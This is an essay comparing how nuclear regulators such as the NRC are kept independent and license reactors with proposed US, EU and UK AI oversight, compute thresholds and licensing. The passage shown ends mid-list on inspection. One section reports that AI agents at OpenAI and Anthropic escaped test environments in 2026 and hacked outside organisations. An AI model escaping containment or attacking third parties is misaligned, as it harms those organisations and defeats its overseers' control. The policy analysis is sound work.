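# How far AI oversight can copy the design of nuclear regulators

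## How nuclear regulators are kept independent and who oversees AI

A nuclear safety regulator is the public body that decides who may build and run a reactor in its country, and on what conditions. In the United States this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), led by five commissioners. ProPublica describes it as the international gold standard and says it influences safety rules in many other countries. A regulator's decisions can determine whether very large investments succeed, and governments usually care about the outcome too. Countries with nuclear power therefore adopt independence measures, which are legal or organisational arrangements that keep safety decisions free from the influence of those who gain from a particular outcome.

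The United States has no comparable regulator for artificial intelligence (AI). Several prominent people want one and cite the NRC as an example. It is unclear whether the NRC's design would work for AI, because its measures were developed for an industry with a small number of operators, large fixed plants, well-understood physics, and one main hazard, the release of radioactive material.

### Calls for an AI regulator

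Senator Peter Welch compared AI systems to nuclear reactors in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified on AI in the US Senate. According to Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, Welch said that nobody builds a reactor without a licence and that an AI system should need a licence and an independent test as well. Altman called this "a great analogy". He has also suggested an NRC for AI, according to Klyman and Piliero (2024) in *AI and the A-bomb*.

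In 2026 the idea of a federal AI regulator moved from a hearing to draft legislation. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, told the Bucks County Beacon that electricity, nuclear energy and aviation each have a federal regulator, and that AI should have one stronger than the existing unit in the Commerce Department. On 10 September, Khanna (2026) again called for an agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes" and added that developers should need certification before releasing a model, with criminal penalties for releasing one without it.

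By the end of that month Khanna was planning a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would create a federal agency to license both the training and the deployment of frontier models, which are the most capable ones. Independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to the agency, which would also set standards for test environments and shutdown controls. Khanna said that he had based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits and not on what AI executives asked for. Whether the agency could use these powers over companies freely would depend on who appoints its heads, who can dismiss them and who funds it.

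Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, offers sixteen short notes on the design of an AI regulator in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). He calls them preliminary, incomplete and tentative. He begins with whether to model the agency on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created as an independent agency with several members and a chair, or on the Environmental Protection Agency, an executive agency with a single head. He leans towards the NRC's form because he thinks five members would deliberate more and bring in more perspectives, and independence would reduce political pressure, though he adds that there are counterarguments.

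He is fairly sure that the commission should be able to investigate, require periodic reports from AI companies, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, and that courts should be able to review most of this. The commission might have to publish a report on risks within 90 days of its creation, weigh costs against benefits when making rules, and sometimes consult the secretaries of defence and state. It should also exchange information with similar bodies abroad.

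Sunstein marks as "not clear" whether AI companies should fund the commission and whether it should have the authority to license. He also doubts that Congress can still make such a body independent after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals. The president might instead promise in public to remove members only for cause, but nobody could enforce that promise. Licences, industry fees and protection from dismissal are three of the main supports of the NRC's position, so Sunstein leaves a good part of its design open, even though he starts from the NRC and wants an AI commission "now". His notes also don't cover inspectors at company premises, the length of members' terms, or how the commission would hire people who understand the models.

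### Independence from industry and from government

A regulator is independent from industry when the companies it supervises cannot steer its decisions through money, control of information, or the prospect of a well-paid job later. When companies do steer its decisions, and it comes to serve them instead of the public, this is usually called regulatory capture. A regulator is independent from government when presidents, ministers and departments with other aims cannot dictate or influence a particular safety decision. This second kind of independence is easy to overlook because a regulator is itself part of the state, but governments have their own interests in the outcome and may want cheap electricity or a lead over a rival country.

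A regulator needs independence from both industry and politicians, since a gap in one undermines the other. A company that cannot influence the regulator's staff can still get its way by lobbying the president, if the president can overrule or dismiss the regulator. And if the regulator takes all its data from the companies and its senior staff expect to work for them, keeping politicians from interfering also keeps them from correcting a regulator that industry has captured.

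Recent pressure on the NRC's independence has come from the government. Congress set up the agency in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, and AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes it as long free from political and industry influence. In 2025, a series of executive orders put it under the supervision of the White House budget office, imposed shorter licensing timelines and required it to consult the departments of defence and energy about radiation limits. AI Now Institute, which campaigns to reinstate the old arrangement, objects that these two departments have an incentive to speed up the adoption of AI and lack relevant experience with radiation limits. The NRC is therefore less independent in 2026 than it was in 2023, when Altman accepted it as a model.

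Article 8(1) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty on civil nuclear power plants, requires each state to have a regulatory body with adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Article 8(2) requires the state to ensure an "effective separation" between that body's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. This covers both power companies and ministries whose job is to expand nuclear power.

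The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safety standards for its member states. Under Requirement 4 of the part of its general safety requirements that covers governments and regulators, the regulatory body must be effectively independent in its safety-related decisions and functionally separate from anyone whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence them. The detailed provisions name pressure from political circumstances, economic conditions and government departments as forms of undue influence.

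Under both texts, an independent regulator can still be held accountable. Parliaments write the law, courts review decisions, and an elected government may decide that the country wants more reactors or none. The protection applies to the judgement of whether a given plant is safe. This partly answers the most common objection to independent agencies, that voters cannot remove the people who run them. The answer is only partial because policy choices and safety judgements can be hard to separate when somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

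Article 7 of the treaty requires licensing, inspection and enforcement, but Article 8 does not specify how a state should achieve the separation. Each state decides, for instance, whether to use fixed terms or industry fees.

### The bodies that oversee AI

Three public bodies come up most often in comparisons with nuclear regulators. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks as evaluating models, under voluntary agreements, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and helping industry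 develop voluntary standards. CAISSI cannot compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models and studies how well their safeguards hold. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release.

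The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the legal power to demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Voluntary agreements give government testers useful access to AI models, but companies can end that access without penalty. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do with fewer or no safeguards. The wider federal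 framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary. The White House finalised it in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

CAISI's independence from government has become a public dispute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) records that Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary in August about the vacancy and the centre's recent silence on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. A plan emerged in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report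 to the president's science and cyber advisers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that a White House official justified the move by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

By November, two former government officials were saying that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics described by ABC News fear that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, and that it might have findings altered or muted to please technology companies. The new reporting line could therefore weaken the centre's independence from both politicians and industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of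 what its British counterpart receives. That argument has some force for a small research unit, but it would be an odd one for a regulator, whose findings have to be believable even when the president dislikes them.

House Science Committee Republicans (2026) published a legislative text, dated 22 June, that would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" by law. This would do more to secure the centre's existence than its independence, because the centre would still sit inside NIST and act under the commerce secretary.

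All three bodies would have trouble meeting Article 8's standard of separating regulation from promotion. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in government, and NIST also gives it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which would ordinarily count as promotion. The British department and the European Commission both have programmes to expand their AI industries. The AI Office can compel companies but is part of the Commission, so a body can have legal power over companies without being independent of efforts to promote AI.

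### Eight measures and what each assumes

Nuclear regulators rely on several measures, each of which depends on some fact about the industry. On the weapons side of nuclear policy, for example, international inspectors count nuclear material in "significant quantities", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is roughly what a bomb requires. This unit is stable because it rests on physics that doesn't change. Kamel argues that a similar threshold for AI, measured in computing power, would keep changing because better algorithms change how much computing power a given result needs.

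The table gives the same kind of condition for eight measures that protect the regulators of nuclear power.

| Measure | What it does for the regulator | Condition it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Nobody may build or run a reactor without the regulator's approval | Operators are few and easy to identify |
| Resident inspection | Inspectors with a permanent workplace at the plant see it for themselves | The hazard stays at a fixed site where a person can observe it |
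| Fees | Licence holders pay for the regulator's work under rules set by law | There are enough payers that no single one can threaten the budget |
| Technical standards | Written criteria limit the room for pressure in a single case | The science is settled enough for a standard to stay valid for years |
| In-house expertise | The regulator's own staff can check a company's claims | The regulator can hire and keep people who know as much as the company's engineers |
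| National jurisdiction with foreign peer review | One authority covers the whole country, and regulators from abroad examine its work | The hazard arises inside the borders of the state that regulates it |
| Safety-only mandate | The regulator has no duty to promote the industry | There is one main hazard, which a law can name and assign |
| Fixed terms | Heads of the regulator serve for set periods, and a president can dismiss them only for stated causes | The law allows limits on dismissal and politicians respect them |

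Most of these conditions concern the technology or the structure of the industry. The last condition is legal and political, and does not depend on what the agency regulates.

### Earlier comparisons of nuclear and AI governance

Scholars have compared the two fields for about a decade. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 studies that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work, screened the titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up the reference lists of the studies she chose. She included studies that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear experience. She excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or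 only proposed extending existing international law to particular uses of AI. The sample probably leans towards people who found the comparison useful, because work that dismisses it in a page or two would seldom meet these criteria.

Three of the four groups in the review cover the early atomic age, international security, and international institutions. Much of the material in them is about bombs, rivalry between states, and treaties. Only the fourth group, on domestic safety regulation, deals directly with regulators such as the NRC, and Hatz describes this group as relatively new.

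The studies in this fourth group recommend that developers prevent harm in advance and settle what counts as an acceptable risk before they build. Wasil and co-authors, for example, recommend "affirmative safety", a principle from nuclear regulation that requires developers to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold. Several studies call for a single external body with deep technical expertise to oversee systems through development, testing and deployment. One proposed adaptation of the nuclear model would let private auditors check a company's governance and security under public supervision, but reserve safety-critical model evaluations for a public body. Other proposals draw on nuclear liability law, which typically holds the operator responsible and requires insurance, and on the reporting of accidents and near misses.

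Hatz finds this group quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks. That optimism is mostly about what a regulator should do. She reports little from the group on how to keep the regulator free of pressure, apart from the demand that it be external.

Across all 43 studies, the differences that recur are these:

- AI is intangible software, while nuclear technology is physical.
- AI advances at unprecedented speed.
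- Private companies dominate AI, while states controlled early nuclear technology.
- Monitoring AI and verifying compliance are very hard.
- There is no worldwide agreement on the risks like the one that followed Hiroshima.

Klyman and Piliero conclude from a similar list that the differences outweigh the similarities. They point out that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments only two, and that no clear line separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one. But they compare AI with nuclear weapons, and some of these differences matter less when the comparison is with civil reactors. Private companies own many American power reactors, for example, and the NRC regulates them. Agreement between the great powers matters much less for a national licence than for a treaty. The speed of change and the difficulty of observing software remain serious problems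 for a domestic regulator.

Hatz argues that the differences between nuclear technology and AI do not make the comparison useless. Transferring a policy directly requires the two fields to be closely alike, but the studies she reviewed also use nuclear history for other purposes, such as borrowing precise concepts or finding out what to avoid. For the latter, the differences are useful because they can show why a successful nuclear policy would probably not work for AI. This is a sound defence of studying the comparison, but it does not support copying the NRC, and Hatz does not claim that it does. She also passes on two cautions from the studies she reviewed, that nuclear technology is a single case and that nobody can rerun its history to see which policies made the difference.

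### Three possible verdicts

A difference between AI and nuclear power is informative only if it affects whether a specific regulatory measure can be copied. For example, the fact that AI is software doesn't determine whether AI oversight can copy industry fees, but it may largely determine whether it can copy inspection. Each measure can therefore be tested by identifying the condition it assumes and checking whether AI in late 2026 meets that condition.

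A measure carries over if it works unchanged and AI meets the condition it depends on. If AI does not meet the condition, the measure can carry over with a stated change that would restore the protection. Some of the work on computer chips in Hatz's review follows the second pattern. Sastry and co-authors accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel, but they keep the idea of controlling a scarce physical input. The change has to preserve the measure's purpose. A licence that a company could get just by filling in a form would not do this, because it would no longer provide the protection.

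A measure fails if it loses the condition it depends on and cannot be altered to work without it. People arguing about AI often confuse two causes of failure. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" say that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, which is a real difference between the technologies. They also say that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, which is a weakness of the nuclear system itself. Sunstein's constitutional doubt also concerns a weakness of the existing system, since it applies to the NRC's commissioners as much as to the members of any new AI commission.

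## Licences: few reactor operators, many makers and users of AI

A reactor licence from the NRC allows a named company, the licensee, to build or run a particular reactor at a particular site. It also gives the NRC most of its power over the company afterwards, because inspectors enforce the licence's conditions and the NRC can revoke it.

### From application to suspension

The NRC is rewriting many of its licensing rules under executive orders issued in 2025. The plants now running got their licences under an older procedure, which people who propose an AI licence seem to have in mind.

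The applicant is the company that will own or operate the plant, usually an electricity company. It can apply for a construction permit first and an operating licence later, or for a combined licence that covers both. It must show that it has the necessary technical competence and money. It files a safety analysis report, which describes the site, the design and the accidents the plant must withstand, with the calculations behind each claim. NRC engineers review the report and send back written questions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing group of experts separate from the staff, gives its own opinion, and people who live nearby can request a hearing. The NRC may grant an operating licence only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant will not endanger the public.

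The licence covers one reactor up to a stated power. It first runs for 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for up to 20 years at a time. The technical specifications attached to it set operating limits and list the equipment that has to work. If a required pump fails, the operators have a fixed number of hours to repair it or shut the reactor down. The company cannot transfer the licence without the NRC's consent.

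Plants change often, and a licensee may make a change without NRC approval if it leaves the technical specifications alone and passes a written list of tests. One test is whether the change would more than minimally raise the frequency of an accident covered by the safety analysis. For any other change, the licensee needs a licence amendment in advance. The NRC can also modify, suspend or revoke a licence by order, with immediate effect if needed for safety. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty.

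### Why the applicant's burden of proof matters

Until the NRC grants the licence, the applicant carries the burden of proof. If the evidence is missing or weak, the plant stays shut. A company that withholds data delays only its own licence, and a shortage of staff makes the regulator slower but not more lenient. A politician who wants the plant open has to get officials to sign a positive finding, on the public record, that a court can review. This is harder to do quietly than getting them to ignore a problem.

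The protection has limits. Delay costs applicants a lot of money, so they and their political allies press for speed, and one of the 2025 orders gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor. The NRC can still refuse the application on the last day. Some of the burden of proof also shifts to the NRC once a plant has its licence. To impose a new requirement on an existing plant, the NRC must usually show that the gain in safety is substantial and worth the cost, unless the requirement is necessary for adequate protection of the public.

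OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an arrangement that resembles a licence but makes release the default. The most capable models would have to go through an evaluation by CAISI (now CAISSI) before public release. The centre could recommend mitigations but not approve or block anything. If it missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

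OpenAI's case has some merit, since a new institution may well be slow at first. The company wants Congress to fund the centre properly before giving it this job, and would make developers publish the findings and explain how they responded. But if the centre were underfunded, OpenAI's plan would let a developer go ahead, whereas a licensing system would make it wait for the regulator. Anyone who wanted weaker oversight could therefore get it by cutting the centre's budget, without overruling a safety finding.

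### Nuclear licensees, including the small ones

The United States has about 95 operating power reactors at some 54 sites. Between 20 and 30 companies run them, and the largest, Constellation, runs about a fifth. The NRC can know each company well, and comparisons with AI usually go no further than this point.

Nuclear regulation also covers many smaller users of radioactive material. Hospitals use it to treat cancer, builders to measure the density of soil, and inspection firms to X-ray welds. Roughly 18,000 specific licences cover such uses, and an official reviewed an application for each one. The NRC handles fewer than 3,000 of them. About 40 "Agreement States", to which the NRC has handed over its authority for these uses, issue the rest under their own laws. The NRC periodically checks that the states' programmes are adequate, and it keeps sole authority over power reactors.

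General licences come below these and take effect by regulation, so users do not have to apply. They cover tens of thousands of users of devices such as factory gauges and glowing exit signs, though some of these users must register. The manufacturer needs a specific licence. To get one, it must show that people without training in radiation protection can operate the device safely. Household smoke detectors, many of which contain a little americium, are regulated even more lightly. The owner needs nothing, although the distributor needs a licence.

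Nuclear regulators require the most proof of safety from whoever creates the largest hazard, and they rely on manufacturers to make small radioactive sources safe for everyone else. They have therefore never had to license everyone the way they license reactor operators.

### Developers, modifiers and deployers

AI has similar layers, but their boundaries are less stable. The top layer is frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, estimate that the United States has five to ten of them, fewer than the companies that run reactors. The next layer is firms that alter an existing model, for instance by training it further on medical or legal text. The largest layer is deployers, the businesses and public bodies that build a model into a product or use it in their work.

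| Nuclear layer | Approximate number in the US | Nearest AI layer |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that run power reactors | 20 to 30 | Frontier developers, five to ten |
| Specific licences for radioactive materials | 18,000 | Firms that alter models |
| Users under a general licence | Tens of thousands | Businesses that deploy a finished model |
| Owners of exempt products | Millions | Ordinary users |

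Nuclear and AI licensing differ in what the people at each layer hold. A hospital's cobalt source cannot become a reactor, so the quantity and type of material indicate the danger fairly well. A small firm that rents access to a frontier model gets much of what the developer built, though the developer can still monitor the firm or cut it off. The developer loses that control if it releases the model's weights.

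Firms that alter models are the hardest to fit into a licensing system. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, such a firm becomes a provider with duties of its own if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This threshold excludes nearly all small modifiers, but it would also miss alterations that remove a model's safeguards, because these take very little computing power.

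### Where three states draw the line

Licensing requires a legal test of who must hold a licence. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) says that a broad definition burdens relatively benign models, while a narrow one misses some that matter.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets AI developers' duties by computing power and revenue. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk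 from internal use.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Late amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds the scope of the two laws now largely identical. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register with the state. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, requires developers to submit their safety practices to an independent audit. No other American jurisdiction requires this, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

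None of these laws creates a licence. New York learns who the developers are through registration, but does not have to make a safety finding before they proceed. The burden of proof also falls on the state, which has to show that a company broke the law to obtain a penalty. The company itself writes the safety framework that the state measures it against. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this as a deliberate choice. Companies hold much of the expertise, so California trusts them to design and disclose their own practices, and gives public bodies some power to check.

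*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three laws and defends their approach. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a reasonable argument about rules, and the lack of settled written criteria is a real obstacle to any AI licence. The laws' modesty also has a political explanation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reviewed state bills up to June 2026 and found that those mirroring industry practice had passed, while more demanding ones had failed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, closely follows the same state laws. Khanna's licensing bill is well outside this consensus.

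California may go further. In November 2026 the state released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

### Testing the compute line

Legislators chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rough estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with one trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold is a rough proxy for danger, and it works only if the most capable models also took the most computing to train.

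That assumption no longer holds up well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN relayed a clarification that this figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models.

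SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the law's release reports and its definition of a safety incident concern frontier models, meaning those above the threshold. The law could therefore cover a company but not several of its strong models. If the state had based a licence on the same definition, those models would not have needed one.

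The gap is likely to grow as the computation needed for a given level of ability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that it falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is also below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25.

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipated this problem. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, just as California's governor was vetoing SB 1047, an earlier bill that also used the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI had improved o1 by training it to reason before answering, and the small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding even though it almost certainly fell below the threshold. They also list questions that a compute rule has to settle, such as whether to count the computing that produced synthetic training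 data and how to treat a failed run that restarts from an earlier point. Whatever the answers, companies can find a way to stay just under the threshold, and officials have a reason to audit compute calculations when they should be looking at safety.

Other technical thresholds also have defects. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a threshold based directly on dangerous abilities would reward developers for not looking for them. That objection seems decisive for any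 regulator that gets most of its evidence from the companies.

### Licensing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover companies instead of models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the list of leading companies changes much more slowly than the list of leading models, and that officials without technical training can follow it. Many serious risks also involve the company as a whole, such as the theft of an algorithm, an employee sabotaging safety systems, or two models that are dangerous only in combination.

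They think frontier AI looks more like banking than drug making, because even a widely used model needs constant monitoring against new attacks. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank can become unsafe overnight through a failure in its own processes, so regulators supervise the institution.

A reactor licence covers one reactor, but the NRC also judges the company's competence and finances, and the licence cannot pass to a new owner without review. An AI licence held by the company would keep these checks on the company.

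A spending test can also miss developers of strong models. If these models keep getting cheaper to train, a small laboratory could build one for far less than $1 billion. A revenue test is worse, because it would miss a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing. The EU lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. This closes the gap but makes the regulator somewhat less independent, because each designation is a discretionary decision that a company or a friendly government can lobby against.

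A company-wide licence would also be hard to take away. When the NRC shut Peach Bottom, the owner's other business and the country's other nuclear plants kept running. Suspending the whole licence of one of five to ten AI developers would cut off all its customers at once and quickly get the president's attention. Having so few licensees makes them easy to identify, but it also makes each one more powerful. The regulator would need the power to stop one model or training run without shutting down the rest of the company.

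Some critics of licensing worry about a different kind of capture, in which established firms use the licence to keep out competitors. Altman's enthusiasm for the nuclear comparison does not reassure them. A high spending threshold reduces this risk for start-ups, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, but it would not help a challenger that has just passed it.

### Control before construction and control at release

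A reactor company needs the NRC's permission to begin building the safety-related parts of a plant, and an operating licence to load fuel. The licence also covers start-up tests, which is sensible because a test can be as dangerous as normal running. The Chernobyl accident of 1986, for example, happened during a test.

Control of AI often begins at release. SB 53 requires a public report on a new frontier model when the developer deploys it, and under OpenAI's plan, the government would evaluate a model before "public release". By then the developer may have used the model internally for months. American authorities have no general power to make a developer wait, although an export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

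AI systems can cause harm while they are still being tested. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and a Claude model attacked three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One topic of the requests was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

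Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. But a Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The two companies may have a strong defence. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies to the incidents. But Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.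 Applying Article 55 fits the law's purpose better, but the exemption is broadly worded, and a court could rule either way.

A nuclear regulator would not have to argue about this, because the licence covers construction and testing by law. Uncertain scope weakens a regulator's independence in practice, because the company can contest jurisdiction for years without anyone deciding whether its precautions were adequate. Even if the Commission wins, it will have acted after the break-ins.

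Moving control earlier leaves regulators with less evidence about a model. A reactor's designer can calculate most of its behaviour before construction, but a developer cannot confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some abilities may be indeterminate until training ends. A permit for a large training run could therefore cover only the precautions: security, containment of tests, monitoring, and the results that would make the company stop. The company would have to provide evidence about the model itself at a second approval, before putting it to wide internal use. This roughly matches the older two-step reactor licence.

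### A licence for developers and another route for deployers

Nuclear-style licensing can work for frontier AI developers with some changes. It depends on operators being few and easy to identify, and in late 2026 frontier developers are. The company should hold the licence. A spending test should determine which companies need one, with a power to designate others that fall below the threshold. The licence requirement should start with large training runs, and developers should need separate approvals before internal deployment and before release. If the regulator does not respond to an application, it should count as refused. OpenAI's request for clear thresholds for re-evaluating later versions is fair. Under a rule modelled on the NRC's for plant changes, developers could make small updates without applying for approval, but would have to apply for any update that could undermine the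 evidence behind their existing approval.

These changes restore the form of the licence, and its strength still depends on whether the regulator can say what counts as enough proof.

Reactor-style licensing does not work for deployers. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the effect of case-by-case duties with HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects decisions such as hiring. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan count millions of harmless uses that such laws could cover. No agency could examine licence applications for that many uses, and approving them unread would protect nobody.

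The rules for radioactive materials are a better precedent for deployers than the rules for reactors. A regulator could require a developer that sells access to a model to prove that untrained customers can use it safely, as the maker of a radioactive gauge must. The developer's licence could also require it to watch for misuse and cut off offenders. Hospitals, banks and other deployers in sensitive fields would still answer to their existing regulators. Firms that substantially alter a model would need their own licence, and whether a change counts as substantial would depend on how it affects the model's safeguards as well as how much computing it took. This arrangement cannot cover open-weight models because it depends on the developer keeping control of the model after the sale.

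## Inspectors on site: where AI work can be watched

A licence comes with conditions, and the regulator has to check whether the company meets them. The NRC relies heavily on resident inspectors for this and has stationed them at plants since the late 1970s.

### What a resident inspector does

The NRC posts at least two resident inspectors to every site with an operating reactor, and specialists from its regional offices join them to inspect areas such as fire protection. A 2025 executive order directed the agency to revise its reactor oversight and cut unnecessary burdens, so parts of this arrangement may change.

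Federal rules require the company to let inspectors examine its premises, activities and records, and to give them a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them. Inspectors who have met the usual security and radiation requirements have the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees. The rules also bar staff from warning one another that an inspector has arrived.

A resident inspector's day usually starts in the control room. The inspector reads the operators' overnight logs, asks about alarms and broken equipment, and sits in on the plant's morning meeting. Every reactor company keeps a list of faults and repairs, and the inspector reads the new entries. The inspector spends much of the remaining time walking through the plant to check, for instance, that the valves of an emergency cooling system are in the right position, or watching a crew test a pump. Residents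 do some of this work at night and at weekends.

If the company's failure to meet a requirement or standard is more than minor, the inspector records a finding and the NRC gives it a colour. For reactor safety equipment, the colour depends mostly on how much the fault raised the core damage frequency, the estimated yearly probability of severe damage to the fuel.

| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per year |
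|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a broken pump raised the estimate from 2 in 100,000 to 8 in 100,000, and the company repaired the pump after a month. The increase of 6 in 100,000 lasted a twelfth of a year, so it counts as 0.5 in 100,000, and the finding is white. A white finding brings extra inspections, and a series of serious findings can lead to a shutdown. The calculation makes it hard for an inspector who has grown friendly with the plant's managers to play down a fault, though the inspector could still fail to report it.

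Resident inspectors see the same managers every day for years, so the NRC tries to stop them from identifying with the company. A posting normally lasts no more than seven years. Inspectors may not own shares in companies on the NRC's restricted list, and agency guidance limits their social contact with plant staff. Supervisors also visit the site to check that the inspectors are still objective.

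On-site inspection assumes that the hazard is in one place and that a person can see much of it. Even at a reactor, inspectors cannot always see the hazard. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, and only a thin stainless steel lining remained when workers found the cavity in March 2002. Resident inspectors had worked at the site throughout, but nobody can reach that part of the vessel while the reactor runs, and the company had cleaned and examined it poorly during shutdowns.

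### Where the evidence is in an AI company

An inspector walking around an AI company's offices would mostly see people typing. The chips that train the models may be in another state, in a data centre that belongs to another firm, and a visit there would show little more than that they were running. Most of the evidence about safety is in the company's computer systems:

- **Training runs:** the settings, the data, the tasks for which the model earns rewards, and saved copies of the model from different stages.
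- **Logs:** the commands that AI agents issue and the reasoning they write out.
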